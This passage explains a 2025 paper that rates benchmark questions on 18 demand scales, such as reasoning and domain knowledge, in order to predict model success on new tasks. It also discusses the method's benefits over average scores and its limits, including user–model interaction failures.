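No one can run a trial for every new kind of task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a way to predict whether a model will succeed at a task. They wrote 18 scales that describe what a question demands, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field it needs and how unusual it is. A language model then rated more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks on every scale.

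The ratings make results from different benchmarks comparable. If a model usually succeeds on questions with a reasoning demand of 2 and usually fails on those with a demand of 4, its reasoning ability is around 3, whichever benchmark the questions came from. The researchers profiled 15 models in this way. They also trained a program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a particular model would answer it correctly. It predicted better than programs that used the text of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on.

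Rating what each task requires addresses a weakness of average scores, which hide differences between tasks. Two invoices may both count as "bookkeeping", but one might require only simple matching while the other depends on an obscure tax rule. A bookkeeper could rate both and expect the model to have different success rates on them, even if no benchmark contains anything like them. Rating a test's questions in the same way could also show that a supposed test of reasoning mostly measures knowledge.

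The method needs fresh results for every new model, and the language model that rates the questions can make mistakes. The method also predicts only answers to written questions, whereas many failures in practice come from how the user and the model interact. In the medical study, exam questions on the same conditions hardly predicted how well participants would do, because the exam didn't require anyone to draw out a missing symptom or choose between the model's suggestions. A user can still rate a list of planned tasks in an afternoon, then properly test those whose predicted success rate is closest to the decision threshold.
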